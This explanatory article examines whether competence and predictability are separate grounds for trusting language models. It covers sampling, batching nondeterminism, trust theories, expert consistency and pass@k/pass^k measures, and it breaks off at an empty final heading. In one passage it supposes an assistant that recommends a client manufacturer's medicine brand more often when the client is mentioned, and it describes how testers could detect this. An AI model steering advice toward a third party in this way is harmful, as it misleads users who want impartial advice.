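# Competence and predictability as separate grounds for trusting language models

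## Trust, competence and predictability defined

Competence and predictability are two grounds on which people may trust a language model. A model is competent at a kind of task if it usually does it correctly. It is predictable if its users can tell what they will get from it, for example because it gives the same answer when asked again or makes errors only where they expect them. Theories of trust often don't distinguish between the two. Language models are difficult for those theories to account for because they can do extremely difficult work and still give varying answers to simple questions.

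In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One result was the first construction of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) counted whether such groups exist among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Three months later Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several leading models get it wrong.

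Models sometimes get a question right on one try and wrong on another, which is stranger than failing it every time. The reliability test described by Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* groups its prompts into families of four close variants and asks each prompt repeatedly. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4 percent of families. It therefore gave at least one wrong answer on about one family in thirteen, although the leading models can answer practically every family correctly at least once. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* reported the same pattern in 2024, when the model earned near-perfect marks on a mathematics exam but got some questions wrong after answering them correctly on an earlier try.

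Are competence and predictability separate properties of language models, or do models behave unpredictably only because they lack competence, a problem that better models won't have? If the two are separate, what could justify relying on a model that is highly capable but unpredictable?

### Trust, reliance and warrant

In the most widely used definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, trust is roughly the willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does because one expects it to perform. Lee and See quote this definition in *Trust in automation*, their review of how people come to depend on machines, but they prefer to call trust an attitude. They worry that a person's willingness to act also depends on things like workload and self-confidence, which have nothing to do with the machine.

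On either definition, trust differs from reliance. Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one's attitude towards it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may distrust a chatbot but use its summaries because the manager insists.

People can trust or rely on a machine more or less than its abilities warrant. Lee and See recount how a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The usual names for these failures are misuse and disuse, respectively.

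The crew's trust was presumably sincere, but it was not evidence of the ship's position. The question here is therefore when reliance is warranted. It is warranted when there is good evidence, given the stakes, that the output will serve its purpose. How much trust people feel is a separate question, worth studying because it affects whether they act on the evidence they have.

The stakes belong in the definition because the same record can justify one use and rule out another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

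### Three readings of competence

Competence is how well a system can do a kind of task. Unless otherwise noted, it is measured by average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. Two other measures require several tries at each task. The ceiling, or pass@k, is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k tries, and the floor, or pass^k, is the share it solves on all k tries. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the top five models had an average accuracy of 96 to 98 percent on single tries. When each family was scored as a unit over four tries, their ceiling was 100 percent and their floor averaged 85.8 percent.

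The most useful figure depends on what the user can do with a failure. The ceiling matters most to someone searching for a proof that a computer can check, because they need only one success and can discard the failures. Someone who sends every output straight to a customer needs to know the floor. But the floor is an awkward measure of competence, because a model must be both capable and steady to score well on it, and a low score alone doesn't show which of the two is missing.

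Suppose two models each get 90 percent of attempts right, but one fails on the same tenth of the tasks in every run and the other fails occasionally on all of them. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, average accuracy does not distinguish these models. An error is systematic if it recurs on the same task in every run, and random if it appears in only some runs of a task. Asking again can expose a random error but never a systematic one, though a user who has learned where the systematic errors occur can avoid them.

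### Four senses of predictability

Predictability is an umbrella term for four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same prompt, run again, gives the same result | A model counts four mugs without steam, and four again on the next run |
| Stability | The result stays the same when wording, format or context changes but the meaning does not | A customer-service agent does the same thing for "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" |
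| Foreseeability | A person or an outside predictor can tell in advance which tasks will succeed | A bookkeeper knows that a model will add up typed figures correctly and misread handwritten ones |
| Calibration | Stated confidence agrees with how often the system is right | Of the answers given with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are right |

Terminology varies between authors. Rabanser and colleagues, the source of the subscription example, use "consistency" for what this table calls repeatability, and treat stability under rewording as one part of robustness. They reserve "predictability" for calibration and discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 80 percent confidence to every answer and is right 80 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user identify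 the wrong answers. Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities.

Only differences that matter for the task count against repeatability as the term is used here, so two results can be "the same" even if their wording differs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates differences of surface form, where two replies use different words but serve the task equally well, from differences in what a system does, such as issuing a refund in one run and escalating the case in the next.

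A system can have any of these properties while lacking others or lacking competence. For example, a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and a range of language models on everyday causal problems, and found that even odd-looking errors on particular problems recurred across models. When errors recur like this, agreement between runs or between models is weak evidence of correctness. Changing one word in a problem, so that a different answer became correct, also made responses more or less accurate. A user who had seen a model answer the original problem would therefore have had little basis for foreseeing how well it would answer the changed one.

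A model can be stable even on questions that have no correct answer. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that eight models gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions about values 100 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for people. This does not show that the models had better values. Stability under one change also does not guarantee stability under another. In the same study, reversing the order of the response options on a survey question moved a Mistral model's answers by about 10.6 percentage points, more than twice the shift in people. A claim that a model is stable therefore means little without a description of what was varied.

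A model's behavior can also be repeatable without being foreseeable. The model might fail on the same odd set of tasks in every run, with no visible pattern that would let anyone guess which tasks they are before trying them. Calibration doesn't require repeatability. If a model gets a question right in seven runs out of ten and states 70 percent confidence each time, its confidence is exactly right even though its next answer is still in doubt.

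### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy customer-service agent with four possible next moves, each treated as a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. The program uses a random number to pick a move according to these probabilities, so in more than a third of runs the agent does something other than look up the order. The probability of looking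 up the order rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at 2. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw can change everything after it, including which tools an agent calls and what information they return.

This kind of sampling is a design choice. An engineer who fixes the random-number generator's starting point and holds everything else constant will get the same text each time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the program then always picks the highest-scoring token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different text on most hosted services.

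The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects, for the operations that a language model uses to produce text, the popular explanation that a graphics chip's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers up differently each time. The same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same data, gives results that agree to the last bit.

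The cause, according to He, is batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how busy the server is. The chip's software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which shifts the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one scores higher. So the answer one user gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

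Horace He and colleagues asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so at that point the responses differed only in wording. After the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical.

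Other work also shows that a single differing token can change the rest of an output. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a smaller model's outputs with and without varying batches. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then differed in one, and had almost no agreement after that. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, these small early differences can affect whether the final answer is right.

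Providers could remove this source of variation, but doing so would slow their systems. In He's trial, a batch of requests that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. Gond and colleagues measured a worse case, in which one request that needed repeatable output slowed ten others sharing its server, and total speed fell by 56 percent. They propose reducing the slowdown by checking only the requests that need repeatable output and redoing them where necessary. However, making output repeatable doesn't make it correct. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the system will give that wrong answer every time, so an error that had been random becomes systematic.

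Wording and format can change a model's answer without any randomness. A rephrased question is a different string of tokens, so the model computes different scores from it and may give a different answer even when the meaning is the same. Earlier conversation can also change the answer, because the model's input is the whole context, including the exchange so far, hidden instructions from the developer, and any documents or search results the system has fetched. Two people who type the same question at the end of different conversations therefore give the model different inputs. Fixing the random-number generator's seed doesn't remove these sources of variation.

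Last, the system itself may change. Hydari and Iqbal note that a provider can update a model or the machinery behind it, and that even services that let users fix the random seed may promise only a best effort at repeating results. Because the name on the screen can stay the same, a user with six months of good experience may have evidence about a model they are no longer using. Their trust may then be unwarranted even if the new version is more accurate on average.

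## What theories of trust and of ability say

Researchers developed most theories of trust by studying either people or machines, such as autopilots and pumps, that do the same thing every time unless they break. In these theories, competence is a reason to trust. Predictability is part of competence in some of them and a sign of good character in others.

### Where predictability belongs

Lee and See group the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, process is how it does it, and purpose is why its designers built it. Pilots might trust an autopilot because it has flown well so far, because they understand the rules it follows, or because its designers built it for this kind of flight. Performance covers "reliability, predictability and ability", so competence and predictability belong to the same group.

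Lee and See's classification of earlier work is less tidy. They list the characteristics that 14 earlier studies gave as grounds for trust, and assign each one to a basis. They always put competence under performance, but they put "predictability", from a 1967 study, and "consistency", from a 1984 one, under process, and "reliability" under performance. This seems to be because consistent behavior lets an observer infer how a trustee works or what principles it follows. An observer can treat a machine's consistent behavior as part of its record or as a clue to how it works.

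Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, say that people judge a trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill within some domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity means following principles that person finds acceptable. They leave out predictability, which they argue other scholars have confused with trust itself. Their example is a boss who always "shoots the messenger". The boss's predictability makes employees less willing to be vulnerable, because they know what will happen if they bring bad news, so they don't bring it.

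The example shows that predictability isn't enough for trust. It doesn't show that people can trust someone who is able and well-meaning but unpredictable, and Mayer and colleagues don't claim that it does. They include predictability under integrity, because people who act inconsistently leave others unsure what their values are. They also mention a precedent in Aristotle, who grouped a speaker's reliability with honesty under character and kept intelligence separate. As a result, two standard theories differ on how to classify "reliability", which the management scholar Mishra had named as a ground of trust. Mayer and colleagues assign it to integrity, whereas Lee and See assign it to performance.

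The boss example also concerns trust more than warranted reliance. Employees who can foresee the boss's temper can plan around it, for example by sending bad news in writing or through someone else. Likewise, a user who knows that a model misreads handwritten figures can type them in. Being able to foresee these failures is not a reason to rely on the boss or the model, but it lets people know when not to.

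Muir's 1994 model of trust in machines connects competence and predictability more closely, by combining two older accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had distinguished three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that people will perform their roles with technical competence, and that they will put others' interests first where duty requires it. The psychologist John Rempel and colleagues, who studied couples, had described trust as growing from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir made a grid with Barber's expectations as rows and Rempel's stages as columns, and wrote in each cell what a person would expect of the trustee.

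*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reproduces Muir's grid, in which j is the party being trusted. The cell for technical competence and predictability reads "j's behaviour is predictable". The next cells in the row are about j having a dependable nature and continuing to be dependable. None of these cells is about doing a task well, so the grid has no place for a machine that sometimes does difficult work brilliantly and sometimes does it badly. Muir expected users to base their trust on predictability first and on faith last, but her later experiments with Moray found a different order.

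Competence and predictability came to share a heading partly because of how the terms developed. Jieun Lee notes that performance, process and purpose, the bases of trust in machines, correspond to predictability, dependability and faith in Rempel's older account of trust within couples. Performance, or how well the machine works, therefore took the place that predictability had held. Lee and See even describe predictability, in Rempel's sense, as similar to ability.

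### Whether questionnaires separate the two

People who use machines might draw distinctions that theorists don't. Researchers look for such distinctions with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions that people tend to answer alike and treats each group, or factor, as a sign of one underlying attitude. If the people who rate a machine as skilled also rate it as predictable, the questions about skill and predictability will form a single factor.

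The best-known questionnaires group their questions in different ways. *Measuring Human-Computer Trust* (Madsen and Gregor, 2000) has separate scales for reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. The reliability scale includes a statement that the system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times, which this reference calls repeatability. The understandability scale covers knowing what the system will do next time, which is closer to foreseeability.

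McKnight and colleagues' 2011 paper *Trust in a Specific Technology* separates functionality, or having the features a task needs, from reliability, or working without failing. An earlier typology of trust between people, by McKnight and Chervany, treated predictability as a separate belief alongside competence, benevolence and integrity. Körber's 2019 questionnaire on trust in automation groups the terms differently, with one scale for "Reliability/Competence" and another for "Understanding/Predictability". The first scale includes a statement that the system might make sporadic errors, and the second includes a statement that it reacts unpredictably. A language model user could agree with both statements because of the same wrong answer.

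Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found 62 trust questionnaires in 173 experimental papers. A third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the experimenters had devised themselves. From 25 questionnaires with several well-tested factors, Razin and Feigh drew up a common list of ten factors. The most frequent, found in 19 of the 25, was "capability-based trust", which combines the belief that a system is competent with the beliefs that it works reliably and can recover from errors.

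| Source | Where competence goes | Where predictability goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | Performance | Performance, though they assign other authors' "predictability" and "consistency" to process |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity, in the form of consistency |
| Muir | Technical competence | The first stage of every expectation, including competence |
| Madsen and Gregor | Technical competence | Reliability and understandability |
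| McKnight and colleagues | Functionality | Reliability |
| Körber | Reliability/Competence | Understanding/Predictability, with sporadic errors under competence |
| Razin and Feigh | Capability-based trust | No factor of its own; reliability goes under capability-based trust |

Predictability isn't one of the ten factors. Razin and Feigh say only that it correlates with capability-based trust. They link Körber's predictability scale to what they call the shared mental model, roughly the user's sense of how well the system understands their interaction, but say that this factor doesn't include predictability. They also put Madsen and Gregor's technical competence under the shared mental model, but the same questionnaire's reliability questions under capability. The common list therefore can't show whether people distinguish competence from predictability.

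Individual studies don't settle whether competence and predictability are separate grounds for trust. McKnight and colleagues' results from 359 people supported treating functionality and reliability as different beliefs. But their reliability questions are about whether a product fails, and a product that fails less often is also better at its job. Körber's scales separate predictability from competence, but only after combining reliability with competence. The wording of the questions can also produce factors. Razin and Feigh warn that similarly phrased questions tend to cluster, and that mixing positive and negative statements can make one attitude look like two.

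A deeper problem is that the results of factor analysis depend on which systems people rated. Suppose everyone in a study rates either a good navigation system, which is accurate and steady, or a bad one, which is neither. Their ratings of competence and predictability will rise and fall together even if they all understand the difference. To test whether people separate the two, researchers would need to include accurate but erratic systems and steady but inaccurate ones.

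Research on trust at work offers indirect evidence, because colleagues vary more than navigation systems do. Colquitt, Scott and LePine combined the results of 132 samples in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), treating consistency and reliability as aspects of integrity, as Mayer and colleagues had. Ratings of ability and integrity correlated at 0.66 after correction for measurement error, where 1 would mean they always moved together. Each still predicted trust when the analysis held the other constant, with a standardized coefficient of 0.39 for ability and 0.15 for integrity.

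People who think a colleague is able usually also think the colleague has integrity, but the two judgments are not interchangeable. This result is weaker evidence about consistency, which is a small part of integrity as researchers measure it. In the scale that Colquitt and colleagues used as a guide, only one of the six statements about integrity mentions consistency, and the others concern things like fairness and keeping one's word. They also suspect that people filling in such scales have trouble distinguishing the qualities.

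### A definition, a regularity or a summary

A theory that puts competence and predictability under one heading may be making any of several claims, which need different kinds of support. Lee and See mostly offer a summary. They describe their three bases as a concise way to sort the information that people use, and the items under performance belong together because an operator learns about all of them from the machine's record. This grouping works as long as the operator considers the whole record, which shows both how often the machine succeeded and how much its results varied. An operator who keeps only the average loses the information about variation.

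Muir's grid comes closer to defining competence as predictability, because at its first stage, expecting competence means expecting predictable behavior. Evidence can't refute a definition, but a definition can still be unhelpful. Anyone who adopted this one would have to call a model incompetent at proving theorems if nobody could predict which theorems it would prove.

Razin and Feigh report that people's ratings of predictability correlate with their ratings of capability. This makes sense for older machines. An autopilot applies a fixed rule to its instrument readings, so the same readings produce the same movement of the controls, and unexplained variation usually means that a part is failing. An operator who takes variation as a sign of incompetence will generally be right. A language model's answers vary by design, because its software samples each one, so variation doesn't mean that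 anything has malfunctioned, and what people learned from autopilots may mislead them. Psychologists have directly studied whether the correlation holds for skilled people.

### Consistency in human experts

In his 1974 paper *Expert Judgment*, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn asked how anyone could recognize an expert in a field where the right answers are unknown. One of the necessary conditions he proposed was that experts should agree with themselves. A pathologist who sees the same tissue sample twice should judge it the same way both times. If the sample has one true diagnosis, two conflicting judgments can't both be right, so a person who often disagrees with their own earlier judgments must often be wrong.

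Weiss and Shanteau turned this idea into a measure in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, published in 2003. They observed that consistency is easy to fake. A doctor who rates every patient's illness as 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent and of no use to anyone. Experts must also tell different cases apart, so the measure is a ratio:

expertise index = variance between judgments of different cases / variance between repeated judgments of the same case

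The index is high when a doctor gives different patients different ratings and gives the same patient nearly the same rating each time. Its main attraction is that it requires no answer key, but for the same reason it can't establish competence. On this account, consistency is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. A doctor who rated illnesses by the patients' height would score extremely well. A language model would also score well if it gave the same wrong answer each time it was asked a question and different wrong answers to different questions.

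Whether predictability is necessary depends on how much of it one demands. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence that professionals' judgments vary a great deal. In one study, 22 physicians read the same 13 images of patients' arteries twice, several months apart, and disagreed with their own earlier readings between 63 and 92 percent of the time. Judges in American asylum cases were 19 percent less likely to approve an application if they had just approved two unrelated ones. At an insurance company, the prices that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55 percent, but executives had expected about 10 percent.

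The insurance figure measures disagreement between people, so it doesn't show that any single underwriter was inconsistent. But the effect is the same for the company's customer, because the price depends on which underwriter happens to be free. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is in a similar position, because the answer depends on which of many possible responses the software draws.

Someone who holds strictly to Einhorn's condition could conclude that these professionals aren't experts, and in some fields that may be fair. Shanteau's comparisons across professions found high consistency among weather forecasters and livestock judges, and much lower consistency among clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who get slower or more ambiguous feedback about their mistakes. But a pathologist could be quite inconsistent and still be a good source of information. Einhorn's pathologists rated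 the severity of the same samples twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.61. If the variation is random, as is usually assumed, the correlation between ratings and the truth could be as high as the square root of that figure, about 0.78.

There is also evidence that inconsistency can hide competence. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical judges who used personality-test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each judge, he fitted a simple formula that predicted the judge's decisions from the scores. The formulas were more accurate than the judges, with an average correlation with the true diagnosis of 0.31, against 0.28 for the judges. One explanation is that the judges knew roughly how to weigh the scores but did so inconsistently, while the formulas weighed them the same way each time.

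A result that Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 weakens this explanation. Formulas whose weights had the right signs but random sizes achieved 0.30 on the same data. Almost any consistent formula would have matched the judges, so their particular knowledge contributed little. Removing random variation can still improve accuracy without adding any knowledge.

The evidence from human experts thus supports a limited version of the regularity. Extreme inconsistency rules out competence where questions have right answers, but moderately inconsistent experts can still be quite competent. The comparison with language models is also imperfect, because people are inconsistent mostly where others expect them to be. A cardiologist may read the same borderline image differently on two occasions but will count four objects correctly both times. Patients can therefore seek a second opinion on the image without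 doubting the cardiologist on simple tasks. When a model occasionally fails on easy questions, its users can't rely on a question's difficulty in this way to decide which answers to check.

### Whether an ability can be erratic

Some philosophers would object that "competent but erratic" is a contradiction. Ernest Sosa, in *Judgment and Agency* and earlier work, treats a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. An archer who hits the target once by luck hasn't displayed a competence, because most of the archer's similar shots would miss. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin's 2024 paper *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* applies a similar idea to machines. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", in a technical sense that doesn't require intentions. If competence is reliable success, an unreliable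 model isn't competent, so competence can't be a ground for trust separate from predictability.

The objection is right that a single success doesn't establish an ability, so the ceiling (pass@k) is a poor measure of what a model can do when someone needs an answer now. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing, which requires no knowledge of the subject, will produce the correct answer at least once in ten tries about 94 percent of the time.

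Someone can succeed reliably enough to count as having an ability without succeeding every time. A leading baseball player gets a hit in about three of every ten official at-bats and clearly can bat, because an untrained person would come nowhere near that rate. Similarly, if a model proves a famous conjecture in one run out of a hundred, that is strong evidence of mathematical skill, because random typing would never produce the proof. But it is very poor evidence that the next run will succeed. The success rate a system needs to count as competent therefore depends on how hard the task is, while the rate it needs before someone can rely on it depends on how serious a failure would be.

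Applying the standards for ability and for reliance to the same system can therefore lead to different verdicts. If a model answers 90 percent of a firm's tax questions correctly, and its errors appear in different places on each run, most people would say that it has some competence at tax. They could consistently add that they don't know whether its next answer will be right. Someone may still insist that only near-perfect success counts as competence, but that would change the meaning of the word and leave the model's record the same.

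### The choice of reference class

Reliability also depends on conditions. Sosa separates a person's underlying skill from the shape they are in and the situation they face. Good drivers keep their skill while asleep but aren't in shape to use it, and when they are awake, an icy road may still prevent them from driving well. One could similarly divide a language model's performance into its trained weights, settings such as the temperature, and the prompt. Lowering the temperature of the toy customer-service agent described earlier made it more likely to look up the order, although the scores stayed the same. Whether it can "reliably" choose the sensible move therefore depends partly on a setting an engineer picked.

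This difficulty appears in two older philosophical debates. In probability, it is called the reference-class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and the chance of reaching 80 differs between them. In the theory of knowledge, it is called the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in a 1998 paper. Some philosophers say that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But when someone sees a maple through a window, the process can be described as vision, vision through glass, or recognizing maples by their leaves, and each of these is reliable to a different degree. Conee and Feldman argue that the theory gives no way to choose which description to use.

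The problem becomes practical when rewording a question changes a model's answer. Suppose a bookkeeper can ask the same question in three different wordings. Over ten runs of each, the model answers correctly every time with the first two wordings but only twice with the third.

- For either of the first two wordings, the model is perfectly reliable.
- For the third wording, it is right 20 percent of the time.
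- Over all 30 runs, it is right 22 times, or 73 percent.
- If 5 percent of the people who ask the question use the third wording, the model is right for 96 percent of them.
- If 60 percent of people use it, the model is right for 52 percent of them.

Each figure is correct for its class, and the model is the same in every class. A developer could cite the first figure to argue that the model has the ability, and a critic could cite the second to deny it.

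Part of what people want from a language model is that it understands a question however it is put, so its ability should be judged across the wordings that customers use, including odd ones. One objection is that odd wordings are bad conditions, and that failing on them should not count against a model's ability, just as missing in a gale does not count against an archer's skill. But this justifies leaving out only the wordings that nobody would use.

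Another reply is to narrow the class until the model is reliable again. If an engineer fixes the prompt, the random-number seed and the server's batch size, the model either always succeeds or always fails. Any success then counts as perfectly reliable, but only trivially, because the class is so narrow that nothing else could have happened. Philosophers raise the same objection, which they call the single-case problem, against theories that describe the process behind a belief too narrowly.

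For deciding whether to rely on a model, it is sensible to narrow a class of questions only as far as users can still tell, before they see the answer, whether their question falls into it. A bookkeeper can do this with "typed figures" but not with "wordings on which the model happens to do well." Lee and See similarly say that trust should be specific, matching what a machine can do in each of its functions and at each moment. That advice works for a machine with a few labeled modes, but it is hard to follow when a model succeeds on one phrasing of a sentence and fails on another.

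On this account, a model can be competent but erratic without contradiction. It may succeed reliably on a class of questions whose limits its users can't see. It may also succeed at a steady rate on a class they can see, with no sign of which attempts will fail. In both cases the model has an ability by Sosa's standard, provided its success rate is high enough for the task, but users can't predict which answers will be wrong.

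Human skills raise the same problem less often, because their boundaries are familiar. Mayer and colleagues point out that ability is specific to a domain. In their example, a company trusts an employee with technical analysis but not with an important customer. Managers can draw that line because they have met many people like this. They have far less experience of which abilities tend to occur together in a language model.

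### What inconsistency shows about integrity

Mayer and colleagues count inconsistency against a person's integrity, which raises the question of whether a model that changes its answers has bad values. In people, inconsistency is often evidence of bad values because it reflects a choice. A manager who punishes one employee for lateness but excuses a friend, for example, knows the rule both times and chooses when to apply it. Mayer and colleagues accordingly restrict their definition of trust to parties whom people perceive as acting with volition.

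If a model counts four mugs on one run and five on the next, the change is no basis for inferring anything about its values. Random sampling or a rounding difference is enough to explain it, and the weights, which would have to contain any values the model has, are the same in both runs. The error is a reason to doubt the count but not to suspect deceit.

Some changes in a model's answers follow a pattern rather than varying at random. Suppose an assistant recommends one brand of medicine in 90 percent of runs when the prompt mentions that the manufacturer is a client, and in 40 percent when it doesn't. Random variation within each version of the prompt can't easily explain that gap, and the change benefits the manufacturer. To find such patterns, a tester has to run each version many times and compare the difference between versions with the variation within them. Weiss and Shanteau make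 the same comparison between cases, but here the versions differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer, so a large difference between them is a bad sign.

Even a pattern like this doesn't prove that a model has dishonest motives, since it could have learned the association from advertising in its training data. But the advice still favors the manufacturer, which gives a patient who wants impartial advice a reason not to rely on it, whether or not the model has anything that amounts to an intention.

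Consistency is no better as a sign of good values. A model that gave every customer the same advice in the manufacturer's favor would be perfectly consistent, like a boss who always punishes bad news. Mayer and colleagues point out that people, too, can be consistently selfish. Testing whether a model's answers are consistent therefore can't replace examining what those answers are.

Integrity in the full sense may belong to the people behind the system. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. If a company promises customers a fixed version of a model and then chooses to replace it without notice, the company has broken its word, and customers can reasonably hold that against it even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

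## What average accuracy hides

The difference between competence and predictability is easy to calculate for the two models described earlier, which both have an average accuracy of 90 percent. Model A is always right on nine tasks in ten and always wrong on the tenth, while Model B is right nine times in ten on every task. They differ on the other common measures of success, and a sensible user would treat them differently.

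### Four measures from one probability

Let p be a model's chance of success on a given task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed number for each combination of task, agent and grading rule. Running the agent again can change the outcome but not p. Average accuracy is the mean of p over all the tasks.

If one run doesn't affect the next, the chance of succeeding on all k runs of a task is p multiplied by itself k times, or pᵏ. The chance of failing on all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over tasks gives the floor and the ceiling:

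floor = mean of pᵏ

ceiling = mean of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed the floor as a measure for customer-service agents. Researchers already used the ceiling for programming tasks.

Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, describes how consistently a model succeeds or fails across runs of the same task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the mean of this value over all tasks. It is 0 if the model has an even chance of success on every task, and 1 if it solves each task either always or never.

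Over five runs, the two models compare as follows.

| Measure | Mean over tasks of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | p | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Floor | p⁵ | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.64 |

Model A's p is always 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged, so its ceiling and floor both equal its average accuracy. Model B is erratic, but it has the higher ceiling because it almost never fails a task five times in a row. Given enough tries, it will solve the tasks that A never solves. However, it gets all five runs right only 59 percent of the time.

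Outcome consistency has two limitations as a measure of predictability. First, a model that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, therefore also reports how often all runs reach the same verdict and how often that shared verdict is wrong. Second, outcome consistency records only success or failure. If there are four mugs and a model counts three, then five, then six, it counts as consistent even though its answer changes each time.

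The formulas also assume that each run starts from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't try again from the same starting point, so a high ceiling is of little use there.

### How far the floor can fall

Average accuracy puts limits on the floor, but they are wide. The lower limit comes from Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions, those whose graphs curve upward, as pᵏ does. For such a function, the mean of its values is at least its value at the mean. For example, if a model's chances on two tasks are 1 and 0.8, their mean is 0.9. The mean of their squares is 0.82, slightly more than 0.9², which is 0.81. For a model with average accuracy a, the floor is therefore at least aᵏ. The upper limit is simpler. Since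 p is never more than 1, pᵏ is never more than p, and so the floor can't exceed a:

aᵏ ≤ floor ≤ a

Model B is at the bottom of this range because its chance of success is the same on every task, and model A is at the top because its chances are all 0 or 1. At an average accuracy of 0.90, the floor can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90 over five runs, and as low as 0.12 over 20. By the same argument, the ceiling is between a and 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves the floor's lower limit and the ceiling's upper limit, and shows that a model reaches them only if its chance of success is the same on every task.

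*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o had an average accuracy of 61 percent and a floor of 25 percent, meaning that it solved 25 percent of the tasks in all eight runs. With that average, the floor could have been anything from 2 to 61 percent.

Milletarì and Kundu explain that the floor should be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising average accuracy, a, to the power k gives the right floor for model B, but for model A it gives 0.59 when the true floor is 0.90. Tran-Truong and Le use this gap as a diagnostic. If the measured floor is well above aᵏ, repeated runs aren't behaving like independent draws with one common chance of success. The gap is 0.31 for model A and zero for model B.

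### What repeated runs reveal

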